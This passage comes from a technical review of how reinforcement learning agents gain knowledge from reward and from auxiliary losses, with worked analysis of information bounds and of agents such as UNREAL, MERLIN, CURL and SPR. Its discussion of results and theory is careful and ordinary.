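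All these targets derive from a single reward, so they add no information about which combinations are rewarded. But the target for room 19 depends on the fact that room 20 comes next, so fitting it teaches the network a little about how situations follow one another. Reward therefore seems able to put knowledge of the environment into a network, but only after the first success, and only knowledge of facts that change the expected return.

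A similar objection applies to the policy gradient. The reward is one number, but the gradient is a long vector, so an update from a single episode may change billions of weights, each by a different amount.

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman writes the update as g = S·A, where A is the advantage and S is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole episode. Given the current policy and the training history, only A depends on the task's reward function, so g can carry no more information about that function than the entropy of A. If A can take B different values, that is at most log2 B bits, however large the network is. If the policy never earns any reward, A never varies and the limit is zero.

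This answers the objection for the reward, but the objection still partly holds for world models. S depends on everything the agent saw and did, so one successful episode can change weights throughout the encoder in ways that depend on 20 pictures, and Schulman's bound does not limit that information. But A multiplies every entry of S. In plain REINFORCE, a failed episode has A = 0, so nothing the agent saw in it affects the weights. A predictive loss has no such multiplier, so the network can learn from the pictures in failed episodes too.

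### Few bits, but about the right thing

Schulman was interested in fine-tuning language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones. If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a tiny set should be enough to hold it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, this provides at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA, which adds about 3 million parameters, performed as well as training the full model. In supervised training on larger datasets, small sets of added weights performed worse than full training.

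This fits the bound but doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed. The change might also need few parameters because the original model could already do most of the mathematics. Schulman restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods. He suggests that an agent that learns to predict its observations and builds a world model could learn more from each episode.

Ord applies similar reasoning to training efficiency. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before learning whether their answer is right, so they get less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long software tasks, he guesses a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. Predicting text provides around 3 bits per token. He presents these figures as upper limits on what the model learns, not estimates of it, and says graded scores for partial success might raise the limits for reward, though probably by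 only a few bits.

Counting bits in this way ignores whether they are relevant to the task. A success-or-failure signal is entirely about the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text concerns something else. If the goal is only correct proofs, the gradients from everything else act largely as noise. This may be why reinforcement learning can improve a language model so quickly. It may also explain why training a model to copy its own successful attempts often works less well than rewarding them, even though copying provides a target at every token.

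Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* that information is only a means to reward for an agent, so it has to weigh how hard particular bits are to acquire against how useful they are. Ord also concedes that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth little. His best guess is that reward teaches narrow skills in depth, while prediction gives language models their breadth.

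It seems right that a few relevant bits can help a network more than many irrelevant ones, but only if the network is already good at most of what the task requires. A model that has learned from trillions of tokens of text succeeds often enough to get a useful signal, and it needs only a small adjustment. The same few bits could not teach it language from scratch. Agents that start from random weights, as most Atari agents do, must learn from reward everything they don't learn in some other way.

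In the original lever task, all 20 of the reward's bits are about the combination and none are about lamps or shutters. The better the reward's bits are aimed at the task, the less reason there is to credit them with the parts of a world model that the task doesn't need.

### Do larger networks pay off with a richer signal?

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that if a lack of information limits reinforcement learning, larger networks should help little when reward is the only signal and more when the signal is richer. They trace this idea to LeCun's cake comparison. Networks for control tasks typically have two to five layers, compared with hundreds in large language models, and earlier attempts to make them deeper had mostly given disappointing results.

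Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning to train simulated robots to reach any goal given as input. One network, the critic, trains without an external reward. It takes a state and an action and learns to identify a state that the robot reached later in the same episode, from a batch that also contains states from other episodes. With batches of 512, a correct choice can carry up to 9 bits, and both failed and successful episodes provide examples. A policy network then learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the current goal.

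The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal. Increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers raised the score from 12.6 to 649 for a simulated humanoid and from 11.4 to 286 for a four-legged "ant" in a winding maze. The gains were proportionally smaller where the shallow network already did fairly well, as in an arm-pushing task (308 to 762). In one humanoid maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 critic layers. Depth also seems to have changed what the critic represented. In the ant's maze, the 4-layer critic rated positions roughly by straight-line distance to the goal, even when a wall was in the way, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the corridors.

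SAC and TD3, standard algorithms that learn values from a sparse reward, did not improve with more than four layers and sometimes got worse. This would be expected if reward provides too little information to make use of a large network, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. SAC and TD3 fit numerical targets that depend on their own changing estimates, whereas the contrastive critic solves a classification problem. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that classification by itself makes value networks easier to scale. Their deep networks also needed a particular combination of architectural features to train well.

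A richer signal wasn't enough either. Two simpler self-supervised methods that learn by imitation failed at every depth on the humanoid and a large ant maze, and only one improved with depth on the arm-pushing task. When contrastive agents learned from a fixed dataset instead of collecting their own experience, extra depth helped little, and in two of three environments it made performance much worse.

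Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of a network's depth from the effect of its data. They let one agent explore and trained two others, one deep and one shallow, only on the data it collected. When the explorer was a deep network, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the explorer was shallow, it covered too little of the environment, and both learners did about equally badly. Even a loss that extracts several bits from every step therefore depends on the agent exploring enough of the environment.

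## UNREAL and the first agents trained on auxiliary tasks

In November and December 2016, well before anyone built very deep contrastive networks, three groups published agents that trained on auxiliary tasks alongside reward. The extra tasks gave the agents more to learn from when reward was sparse. Most of the extra training in DeepMind's UNREAL, the best known of the three, isn't prediction of observations, although people often cite UNREAL as evidence that agents get their knowledge of the world from prediction. The evidence from the other early agents is also mixed. Contrastive losses, self-predictive losses and explicit world models have since largely replaced these agents' auxiliary tasks.

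### The base agent and its extra tasks

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built UNREAL on A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an existing agent in which many copies play in parallel and update one shared set of weights. Each frame, an 84-by-84 colour image, passes through a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The network's output, the previous action and the previous reward then go into an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. The policy and the value estimate are linear read-outs of the LSTM. Training moves the value estimate towards the sum of up to 20 further rewards plus an estimate of what follows, and the policy learns from the advantage.

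UNREAL adds three tasks, which all train on a replay buffer containing the agent's 2,000 most recent steps.

*Pixel control* is reinforcement learning on invented rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues divided the central 80 by 80 pixels of the image into 400 cells and gave each cell its own reward, the average amount by which its pixels changed since the previous frame. For each cell *c*, the network learns Q(c)(s, a), the discounted total change that the agent could cause there by taking action *a* and then doing whatever changes that cell most. The loss is the usual one for Q-learning,

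L(c) = (R(c) + γⁿ·max Q(c)(s′, a′) − Q(c)(s, a))²,

where R(c) is the discounted change in the cell over the next *n* steps, s′ is the situation after them, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With 17 possible actions, that makes 6,800 outputs at every step. The agent never acts on any of them. They only shape the convolutional network and the LSTM.

In *reward prediction*, the network sees three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Half of the training sequences lead to a reward, however rare rewards are in the game. If reward came on one step in a thousand, a predictor trained on ordinary experience would be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting zero, and it would learn very little about what precedes a reward. DeepMind (2016) explained that training more often on rewarding histories helps the agent find visual features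 that predict reward. Oversampling would bias a value function towards overestimating returns, but here the bias only affects the features because nothing else in the agent uses the reward predictor's output. The task trains the convolutional network and bypasses the LSTM.

*Value replay* simply repeats ordinary value learning on stored steps, without oversampling rewards.

The complete loss is

L(UNREAL) = L(A3C) + λ(VR)·L(VR) + λ(PC)·Σ L(c) + λ(RP)·L(RP),

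where VR, PC and RP stand for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction. Jaderberg and colleagues set λ(VR) and λ(RP) to 1. They tried values of λ(PC) between 0.01 and 0.1 in 3D mazes and between 0.0001 and 0.01 in Atari games, where the amount of pixel change differs greatly from game to game.

Balanced sampling can't help before the agent has found a reward. In the lever task, the buffer would cover 100 episodes and the agent would succeed about once in a million, so the buffer would contain a rewarded step about 0.01% of the time. Until the first success, the agent would learn about the rooms only from pixel control. Hare treated UNREAL as one remedy for sparse rewards and combined its auxiliary tasks with curiosity-driven exploration, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

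### Scores and learning speed

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D environment later released as DeepMind Lab. In some levels the agent collects fruit, in others it finds a goal in a maze, and two are games of laser tag. The mazes contain apples worth 1 point and a goal worth 10, so reward is much less sparse there than in the lever task. The researchers trained each agent with many combinations of learning rate and entropy bonus and averaged the three best runs.

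UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C. It matched A3C's best score about ten times faster on average, and 18 times faster in one maze. The paper describes the final result as more than twice A3C's, which is true of the medians (92% and 45%) but not the means. The slides for the ICLR 2017 talk list a 60% improvement. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%, so a few very high scores probably account for much of the mean.

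Each auxiliary task on its own improved A3C substantially on Labyrinth and made it less sensitive to the learning rate and entropy bonus. Combining tasks helped further. But UNREAL also trains on stored steps, while A3C uses each step once, so UNREAL gets more gradient updates from the same amount of play. Value replay only adds more training on the real reward.

### Evidence for denser targets more than for prediction

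These results don't show that agents learn about the world by predicting it. Two of the three tasks, reward prediction and value replay, get their targets from the real reward, so their gradients are reward gradients. Pixel control doesn't use the real reward, but it doesn't train a forward model either. Its outputs are discounted totals of pixel change over many steps, so the agent can't use them to predict the next frame or chain them into a rollout. In the rooms with levers, pixel control could teach the network that the left lever in room 7 changes the part of the picture with the lamp, without teaching it whether the lamp goes on or off, because both change the pixels by the same amount.

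Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that learning a model of the environment might help as an auxiliary task, but that nobody had yet shown it to work in visually rich environments. They argued for training agents to control what they observe, using the example of a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. To predict how much red it can get, the baby has to know that it can pick up a red object, crawl towards one or cry until a parent brings one. It wouldn't need to know this to reconstruct the red in an image.

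Jaderberg and colleagues also compared pixel control with two alternatives on three maze levels, tuning each method separately. One alternative predicted the immediate change in the pixels without learning to control it, and the other reconstructed the input image. Pixel control worked best, followed by predicting changes and then reconstruction. Reconstruction sped up early learning but left the final scores below those of plain A3C. They suspect that it trains the network too much on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

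So UNREAL supports the claim that denser targets shape better features more strongly than the claim that prediction builds a world model. Even the claim about features is uncertain, because none of these comparisons used uninformative targets like the random-network outputs that helped Lyle and colleagues' agents. Some of UNREAL's improvement might therefore come simply from keeping the network trainable.

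Pixel control requires information about which actions change which parts of the screen, so UNREAL may well have had an implicit model of those effects. But the experiments measured scores, learning speed and robustness, which don't show whether it had one.

### Which extra targets helped

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) compared a wider range of auxiliary tasks on six Atari games. They collected 100,000 steps of random play, trained an encoder on them without any policy learning, and then trained the whole agent with A3C. In one task, they replaced a frame in a short sequence with one from another moment, and the encoder had to identify the replacement. In another, called inverse dynamics, it had to infer the actions taken between frames. The others included classifying the reward and reconstructing the image through a narrow bottleneck with a variational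 autoencoder.

Pre-training on swapped frames, inverse dynamics and reward together made learning 1.3 times as data-efficient over the full run and 2.7 times over the first 10 million updates. Final scores were between 99% and 111% of the baseline. Reconstruction mostly hurt performance, with final scores of 51% of the baseline in BeamRider and 62% in Breakout. This agrees with the result on Labyrinth, but prediction did not clearly outperform reconstruction. The swapped-frame task, which is the closest of these to predicting what comes next, ended at 61% in BeamRider and 37% in Breakout when used alone. Final scores with inverse dynamics were never below 96%.

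Part of the problem may be that random play looks different from skilled play. In Pong, Shelhamer and colleagues found that inverse dynamics didn't help as pre-training but did help when trained jointly with the policy on the agent's current experience. They said explicitly that they wanted the gradients from these tasks, not necessarily a working model of the environment.

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) trained agents in a 3D maze on auxiliary tasks that did not involve predicting the future. The agent had to estimate a coarse depth map of its current view by assigning each point in a 4 by 16 grid to one of eight distance bands, using depth labels from the simulator. Some versions also had to detect whether the agent had returned to a place it had visited earlier in the episode, which roboticists call loop closure.

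Predicting depth from the LSTM improved learning in all five mazes. In a large maze with a goal that moved between episodes, it raised the area under the learning curve, which reflects both speed and score, from 37 to 82. UNREAL's reward prediction raised the area to 68 in that maze, but lowered it from 143 to 128 in a small I-shaped maze. Adding reward prediction to depth prediction made little difference. These comparisons may slightly overstate the benefit of depth prediction, because the agents with only reward prediction or no auxiliary task trained on clipped rewards, which made an apple worth as much as the goal. Without clipping, the agents with no auxiliary task did worse.

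Mirowski and colleagues also gave an agent the depth map as an extra input. That agent had more information about its surroundings at every step than one that had to estimate depth from colour, yet it learned less well. This supports the denser-targets explanation quite directly, because depth helped more as a prediction target than as an input.

### What the trained networks contained

Shelhamer and colleagues deleted the policy and value output weights of a trained agent to test how much of its learning was in its representation. Retraining restored the agent's performance in far less time than the original training took. Most of A3C's training time therefore seems to go into learning the shared features.

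They then froze the features of agents trained only on reward and trained new outputs on them for the auxiliary tasks. In four of the six games, these outputs identified the swapped frame with only 33% to 43% of the accuracy of a network trained entirely for that task, so they were correct at most 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In Pong and Breakout, they reached 91% and 117% of that network's accuracy. In most of the games, then, training on reward alone apparently produced features with little easily readable information about which frames follow which.

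Mirowski and colleagues used a linear probe to decode the agent's position in the maze from its LSTM. None of the depth agent's losses used its position as a target. The scores below are averages over the five best runs, and the probe results are for the single best agent.

| Maze | Reward only: score | Reward only: position | With depth prediction: score | With depth prediction: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
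| I-shaped | 244 | 88% | 268 | 62% |
| Small, fixed goal | 98 | 89% | 119 | 95% |
| Large, fixed goal | 153 | 80% | 200 | 94% |
| Small, moving goal | 65 | 51% | 96 | 86% |
| Large, moving goal | 57 | 33% | 103 | 72% |

In most mazes, the agent with depth prediction had much more information about where it was. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth prediction, though, because that agent also had a second LSTM layer and received its own velocity as input, from which a network can work out its position.

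In the I-shaped maze, an agent can earn more reward without knowing its position better. The maze's opposite arms look nearly identical and require the same sequence of turns. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that an agent can use one routine for two arms, so it doesn't need to represent exactly where it is.

Training the reward-only agent for twice as long in the large maze with a moving goal raised its score from 57 to 90 and the probe's accuracy from 33% to about 65%. The agent with depth prediction had done better on both measures in half the time. Mirowski and colleagues conclude that auxiliary tasks do more than speed up learning. They may be right, but the reward-only agent was still improving and had closed most of the gap in position accuracy. An agent can therefore learn a good deal about its position from reward gradients alone, at least when there are apples along the way.

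### A memory trained by prediction

MERLIN comes much closer to a test of prediction. Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, designed it for tasks in which the agent has to remember things it can no longer see. It has a policy and a separate "memory-based predictor", which works as follows at each step:

1. Before the new observation arrives, the predictor uses its memory and the actions so far to compute a probability distribution *p* over the next state variable *z*, a compressed description of the situation.
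2. It corrects this with the observation to get a second distribution *q*, and draws *z* from it. In the 3D tasks, *z* has 200 numbers, while the image alone has 12,288.
3. It stores *z* in an external memory, which the policy can read but not write to.
4. Separate decoders try to recover the image, velocity, text instruction, last action and last reward from *z*, and to predict the future return.

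The loss is the sum of the decoders' errors and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q ‖ p), which measures how far the prediction was from the corrected estimate. Training therefore includes learning what follows an action. A stop-gradient prevents the policy's gradient from reaching the predictor.

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with agents trained end to end, in which the policy gradient and value learning shape what the agent stores. One had a plain LSTM and another had an external memory much like MERLIN's. In the largest maze, MERLIN reached the goal 24 times in 90 seconds, compared with 11 times for each of these two agents and 19 for professional game testers. In a card game about matching pairs, MERLIN learned an optimal strategy and the end-to-end agents failed. UNREAL did worse than all of them in the comparisons that included it.

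The task most relevant to where the agent's knowledge comes from begins in a T-shaped maze, where the agent collects apples and can see a different object in each arm. Neither object earns a reward yet. The agent then collects apples in a long corridor before returning to the maze, where the doors are now closed and a glass case shows one of the objects. The agent has one chance to choose the arm that contains that object. MERLIN learned to do this, while the end-to-end agents chose at random. A predictive loss trains an agent to store the objects when it sees them, whereas the policy gradient can only do so through a reward that comes much later.

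In most tasks, training carried gradients back over only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, which put the end-to-end agents at a disadvantage. Extending this window tenfold improved the end-to-end agent with external memory on some tasks, but the agent needed much more training and still did worse than MERLIN. In the card game, the window already covered the whole episode, so a short window can't be the only reason end-to-end training failed.

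MERLIN's memory still depends on reward. The gradient from predicting the return passes into *z*, and Wayne and colleagues found that removing this prediction badly damaged performance. Keeping only the return prediction was harmful too. Giving the return very little weight made *z* insensitive to reward, and giving it too much made *z* lose information from the other senses. The agent that predicted images best did not perform best. The return prediction became sensitive mainly to the pixels showing the goal, but not when they blocked its gradient into *z*.

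Also training the predictor with the policy gradient made almost no difference in a goal-finding task. Wayne and colleagues conclude from this that a memory can work without that gradient. But the gradient from return prediction reached *z* in both cases, so the test doesn't show what MERLIN would have learned without any gradient from reward.

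## What reconstruction, contrastive and self-predictive losses make a network represent

Many agents built after MERLIN use a simpler auxiliary loss from one of three families. A reconstruction loss trains the network to reproduce an observation, a contrastive loss trains it to pick the matching observation out of a set, and a self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own features of a later observation. The three can produce very different features from the same observations, and only some versions train the network on the effects of actions.

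### Reconstruction

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an observation *o* into a short list of numbers *z*, and a decoder D, which tries to restore the observation from *z*. The loss is the sum of the squared pixel errors:

L(rec) = ‖o − D(E(o))‖².

The SAC+AE agent trains an autoencoder alongside SAC. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tested a version whose encoder compresses three stacked colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, into a vector *z* of 50 numbers.

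Because *z* is so small, the network has to leave things out, and what it leaves out depends largely on pixel counts. Suppose the lamp in room 7 covers 10 pixels and a curtain covers 400. Each is independently in one of two states with equal probability, and each changes the brightness of its pixels by 0.5. If *z* contains nothing about the lamp, the decoder's best output is halfway between on and off. This is wrong by 0.25 in every lamp pixel, which adds 10 × 0.25² = 0.625 to the squared error. Leaving out the curtain adds 25. A network with room for only one of them therefore keeps the curtain, even if the reward depends on the lamp.

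This loss uses one observation at a time and no actions. It would be exactly the same if someone shuffled the agent's whole experience like a pile of photographs. The features may still contain everything a predictor would need as input, since perfect reconstruction means that nothing in the picture is missing from *z*. But no part of the network has had to learn what happens next. To train it on consequences, engineers have to give the decoder the action *a* and make the next observation *o′* the target:

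L(next) = ‖o′ − D(E(o), a)‖².

Now the network can only get the lamp right if it has learned which lever lights it.

### Matching two crops of one image

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, train the encoder to recognise two views of the same moment. They take a short stack of frames from the agent's experience and crop it twice at random. The encoder turns one crop into a list of features *q*. A second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first one's, turns the other crop into *k*₊. It also encodes crops of the other frame stacks in the batch, which gives the non-matching candidates *k*ᵢ. The loss, InfoNCE, is

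L(q) = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)) ],

where qᵀWk is a similarity score and the matrix W is learned. If the matching crop scores 2 and two others score 0, the network gives the match a probability of 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If all three score the same, the loss is 1.10.

Features reduce this loss by ruling out candidates. In a batch of 512 pictures from the 20 rooms, each showing a room just after a lever pull, identifying the wallpaper leaves about 26 candidates. Detecting whether the lamp or the shutter has changed narrows these to about 13, which are all alike. The wallpaper provides 4.3 bits and the lamp 1 bit. The number of pixels the lamp covers doesn't matter, as long as the network can detect it. The network can discard anything that the whole batch has in common and anything that cropping changes. A typical crop cuts a 100 by 100 pixel image to 84 by 84, so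 an object's exact position in the frame is a poor clue, and a lamp near the edge may be missing from one of the views.

CURL's contrastive loss doesn't use actions either. The frame stacks show some motion, so the features may include an object's speed, but the network never has to predict a later moment. Deleting the record of actions and shuffling the order of the frame stacks would leave the loss unchanged. Other contrastive losses do train on consequences. In Wang and colleagues' contrastive reinforcement learning, the critic receives a state and an action and must identify a state that came later. Whether a loss trains the network to represent consequences therefore depends on its inputs and target, not on the family it belongs to.

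When CURL appeared, its median score after 100,000 steps on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated robot tasks, was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent that learns from rollouts of an explicit world model. On most of the 16 tasks, CURL matched a SAC agent that received the robot's true physical state instead of images. Both the contrastive loss and value learning update CURL's encoder, although engineers can detach the encoder from value learning.

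### Predicting one's own features

*Self-Predictive Representations* (SPR) uses neither pixel targets nor non-matching examples. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, added it to a version of Rainbow, the Atari agent from the experiments on fading features. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current frames into features *z*.
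2. A transition model takes *z* and the agent's action and outputs predicted features for the next step. It then takes its own prediction and the next recorded action, and so on for up to five steps.
3. A target encoder computes the features of the frames that actually followed. After every update, its weights θ̄ move towards the main encoder's weights θ by the rule θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ. A stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing them directly.
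4. Small extra layers shorten the predicted and actual features to ŷ and ỹ, and the loss compares their directions:

L(SPR) = −Σ cos(ŷ(t+k), ỹ(t+k)), summed over k = 1 to 5.

If the network predicts (1, 0) and the actual vector is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the prediction adds −0.6 to the loss. Five perfect predictions give a loss of −5. The full objective adds twice this loss to Rainbow's value-learning loss, so reward gradients also reach the encoder.

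SPR's median score over 26 Atari games was 0.415 after 100,000 steps per game (about two hours of play), on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert. This was 55% higher than the previous best.

SPR's loss trains the network to predict future features from actions, so it can train a model of consequences, but the consequences covered depend on what the features already encode. If the encoder leaves out lamps, the target leaves them out too, and the loss doesn't penalise the omission. An encoder that outputs only the room number can satisfy the loss perfectly, and its transition model can ignore the lever. The loss for predicting the next picture would penalise such an encoder heavily. An action input and a future target are therefore necessary for training a model of consequences, but they aren't sufficient when the targets come from the network's own features.

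### Why the features do not collapse

An encoder that outputs the same features for every observation reduces a self-predictive loss to zero, because the next features are always predictable. Self-prediction has no signal from outside the network to prevent this. Value learning also uses the network's own estimates as targets, but it adds the real reward at each step, which rules out this solution as soon as rewards vary.

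Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the features usually survive anyway. They study a simplified case with a finite number of states, a fixed policy and no reward. A table Φ lists *k* features φ(x) for each state *x*, and a matrix P predicts the features of the next state *y*:

L = E‖e‖², with the error e = Pᵀφ(x) − φ(y).

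They assume that P is always the best predictor for the current features. As in any least-squares fit, the remaining error is then uncorrelated with the inputs, so E[φ(x)eᵀ] = 0. With a stop-gradient on the target φ(y), and leaving out a constant factor, the table changes as

dΦ/dt = −E[x eᵀ]Pᵀ,

where *x* now stands for a list with a 1 in the current state's place and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by Φᵀ turns *x* into φ(x), which gives

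Φᵀ dΦ/dt = −E[φ(x)eᵀ]Pᵀ = 0.

So ΦᵀΦ never changes. Each column of Φ lists one feature's values across all states, and ΦᵀΦ determines the columns' lengths and the angles between them. Learning can therefore rotate the columns together, but it can't shrink them to zero or merge them into one.

A two-state example from the paper shows what this guarantees. Suppose a lamp changes between on and off with a probability of 90% at each step, and the network has a single feature, with value *a* when the lamp is on and *b* when it is off, where a² + b² = 1. The best predictor multiplies the current feature by

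p = 0.1 + 1.8ab.

Learning can stop at a = b = 0.71, where p = 1 and the loss is 0. The feature then has the same value in both states, so it contains no information about the lamp. Learning can also stop at a = 0.71 and b = −0.71, where p = −0.8 and the loss is 0.18. This feature shows whether the lamp is on, and the predictor has learned that the lamp will probably change state. The uninformative feature has the lower loss, so a low self-predictive loss is not evidence of a good model.

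With the stop-gradient, a feature that starts near the informative solution stays there. Tang and colleagues say it moves to another resting point, where p = 0, but their equations seem to imply that learning moves away from such points. Without the stop-gradient, the network could also reduce its error by making the targets smaller, so the length *r* of the informative feature would follow dr/dt = −0.36r and decay to zero.

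A single feature can still become constant in this theory. With two or more features that start at right angles, at most one direction can be constant, and the rest must vary between states. If transitions between states are equally likely in both directions, learning also never reduces the sum of the squared entries of P. This sum is largest for the features that persist or alternate most reliably. Under these assumptions, self-prediction tends to keep predictable features and drop random ones.

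Tang and colleagues simulated two features in 100 randomly generated environments. The features stayed nearly at right angles, as the theory predicts, but began to merge when they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. In real agents the predictor is usually much smaller than the encoder, so it can learn faster and stay close to the best predictor. The slow-moving target encoder may matter less than the stop-gradient, since SPR with image augmentation works well at τ = 0, where the target encoder is the current encoder with its gradient blocked. DeepMDP, an earlier agent, let gradients flow into its targets, and Schwarzer and colleagues note that it was prone to collapse and needed an additional reconstruction loss.

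The theory supports only part of what "world model" means here, because the transitions it describes are averaged over a fixed policy. If the lever agent pulls at random, the lamp lights half the time, and that average doesn't show which lever lit it. A loss like SPR's, which receives the action, can capture the effect of each lever, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### What each kind of prediction guarantees

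Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, classify representations by what one can compute from them:

- A *value-sufficient* representation determines the optimal value of every action. Ordinary value learning aims at this.
- A *self-predictive* representation, together with an action, determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next features.
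- An *observation-predictive* representation, together with an action, determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation.

Every observation-predictive representation is also self-predictive, and every self-predictive one is also value-sufficient, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the original lever task, 21 states are enough for the optimal values, with one for each room while every pull so far has been right and one for when an earlier pull was wrong. These states are also self-predictive, because the current state and the lever pulled determine both the reward and the next state. They leave out the lamps. Only an observation-predictive representation has to include the lamps and shutters, even after a wrong pull has made the reward unreachable.

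Ni and colleagues also prove that an agent with accurate optimal values and perfect self-prediction doesn't need a separate reward predictor, because its value function Q already contains the reward:

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ·E[max Q(z′, a′)].

For the right lever, this gives 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0 in room 19 and 1 − 0 = 1 in room 20.

Before a sparse-reward agent first succeeds, its value targets are all zero, so constant features can satisfy both those targets and the self-predictive loss. Only the initial weights and the learning dynamics that Tang and colleagues describe then keep the features varied. Constant features do badly from the start at reconstructing images, predicting the next image or matching crops. This seems a good reason to prefer targets taken from observations when reward is very rare, although it doesn't show that such targets lead to higher scores.

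Many published agents fit this scheme. SPR aims to learn a self-predictive representation, and Ni and colleagues class MERLIN as an observation-predictive method. MuZero learns values and rewards but has no loss tying its predicted features to later observations. EfficientZero, a successor, adds one. Ni and colleagues also built a minimal agent, a standard actor-critic with one self-predictive loss, and tested it on standard tasks, tasks with distractors, and partially observable tasks with sparse rewards. They report that the results supported their theoretical predictions.

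Evidence on when self-prediction improves scores is more mixed. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) added a self-predictive loss to the value network of an agent that learns only from its current policy's experience. The loss was crucial in some environments but harmful in others. The paper conjectures that it helps the network retain information when the reward is uninformative. This would fit the results of Lyle and colleagues, who got a similar benefit from random targets, so an improvement might again have little to do with what the network predicts. Echchahed and Castro consider reward prediction especially useful when rewards are *not* sparse.

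### The augmentation objection

The strongest challenge to the performance evidence is that much of the improvement came from cropping the images. CURL adds a contrastive loss to plain SAC, but it also feeds randomly cropped images to the value network. RAD and DrQ perform very well using such data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) without any auxiliary loss. RAD crops or shifts each image before ordinary training, and DrQ also averages the value estimates for two altered copies. Schwarzer and colleagues concluded from RAD's results that most of CURL's benefit comes from augmentation.

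Li and colleagues attached 19 self-supervised losses or hand-made combinations of them to the same SAC agent, with the same random crop from 100 to 84 pixels. They trained each version ten times for 100,000 steps on six DMControl tasks. The table gives average scores for five of the tasks, leaving out the best and worst quarter of runs.

| Agent | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
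| SAC, no augmentation | 225 | 121 | 239 | 205 | 100 |
| SAC, random crop | 563 | 172 | 725 | 654 | 422 |
| Crop + contrastive loss (CURL) | 472 | 215 | 718 | 570 | 443 |
| Crop + reconstruction (SAC+AE) | 389 | 292 | 799 | 481 | 403 |
| Crop + prediction of next features and reward | 751 | 216 | 865 | 882 | 473 |
| RAD | 786 | 388 | 910 | 509 | 522 |
| DrQ | 692 | 360 | 936 | 714 | 524 |

Cropping alone accounts for most of the improvement over plain SAC. With the same cropping, CURL's contrastive loss raised the score in three of the six tasks and lowered it in the other three. Of the 19 losses, 11 failed to improve on cropping overall, and none did as well as RAD or DrQ. An evolutionary search looked for the best weighted combination of losses across all six tasks at once. The resulting agent was slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ. Crop size often mattered more than the loss.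 Cropping from 88 pixels instead of 100 doubled the score in the cheetah task and more than halved it in the walker task.

On seven Atari games, by contrast, augmentation made the baseline agent worse, and only reconstruction gave a significant improvement. Jaderberg's and Shelhamer's groups had found that reconstruction mostly hurt. Li and colleagues conclude that no single loss or augmentation works best everywhere.

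Random cropping builds in the assumption that a small shift of the image doesn't change its value. This assumption is correct and useful, but the engineer supplied it, and the agent didn't learn it from reward or prediction. Augmentation therefore doesn't show that reward is a source of knowledge either.

The most relevant reply in defense of predictive losses is that these tasks give reward often. In the cheetah task, reward rises with running speed. The reacher task gives reward only when the arm is within a set distance of its target, but even SAC without augmentation scored 205 out of 1,000, so it was receiving reward about a fifth of the time. Agents that get reward this often have less need of another signal. Augmentation also can't help before the first reward, because cropping an image with a value target of zero only produces more images with a target of zero.

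This reply is right about the lever task, but Li and colleagues' test on a real robot arm counts somewhat against it. The arm's reward was fairly sparse, at 1 when it was close to a target object and −0.001 otherwise. It learned nothing useful without augmentation, and cropping alone beat both CURL and a combination of losses from the evolutionary search. Still, training lasted only 500 episodes, so the arm must have found the target quite often. None of these experiments used a reward nearly as rare as one that random behaviour earns once in a million episodes.

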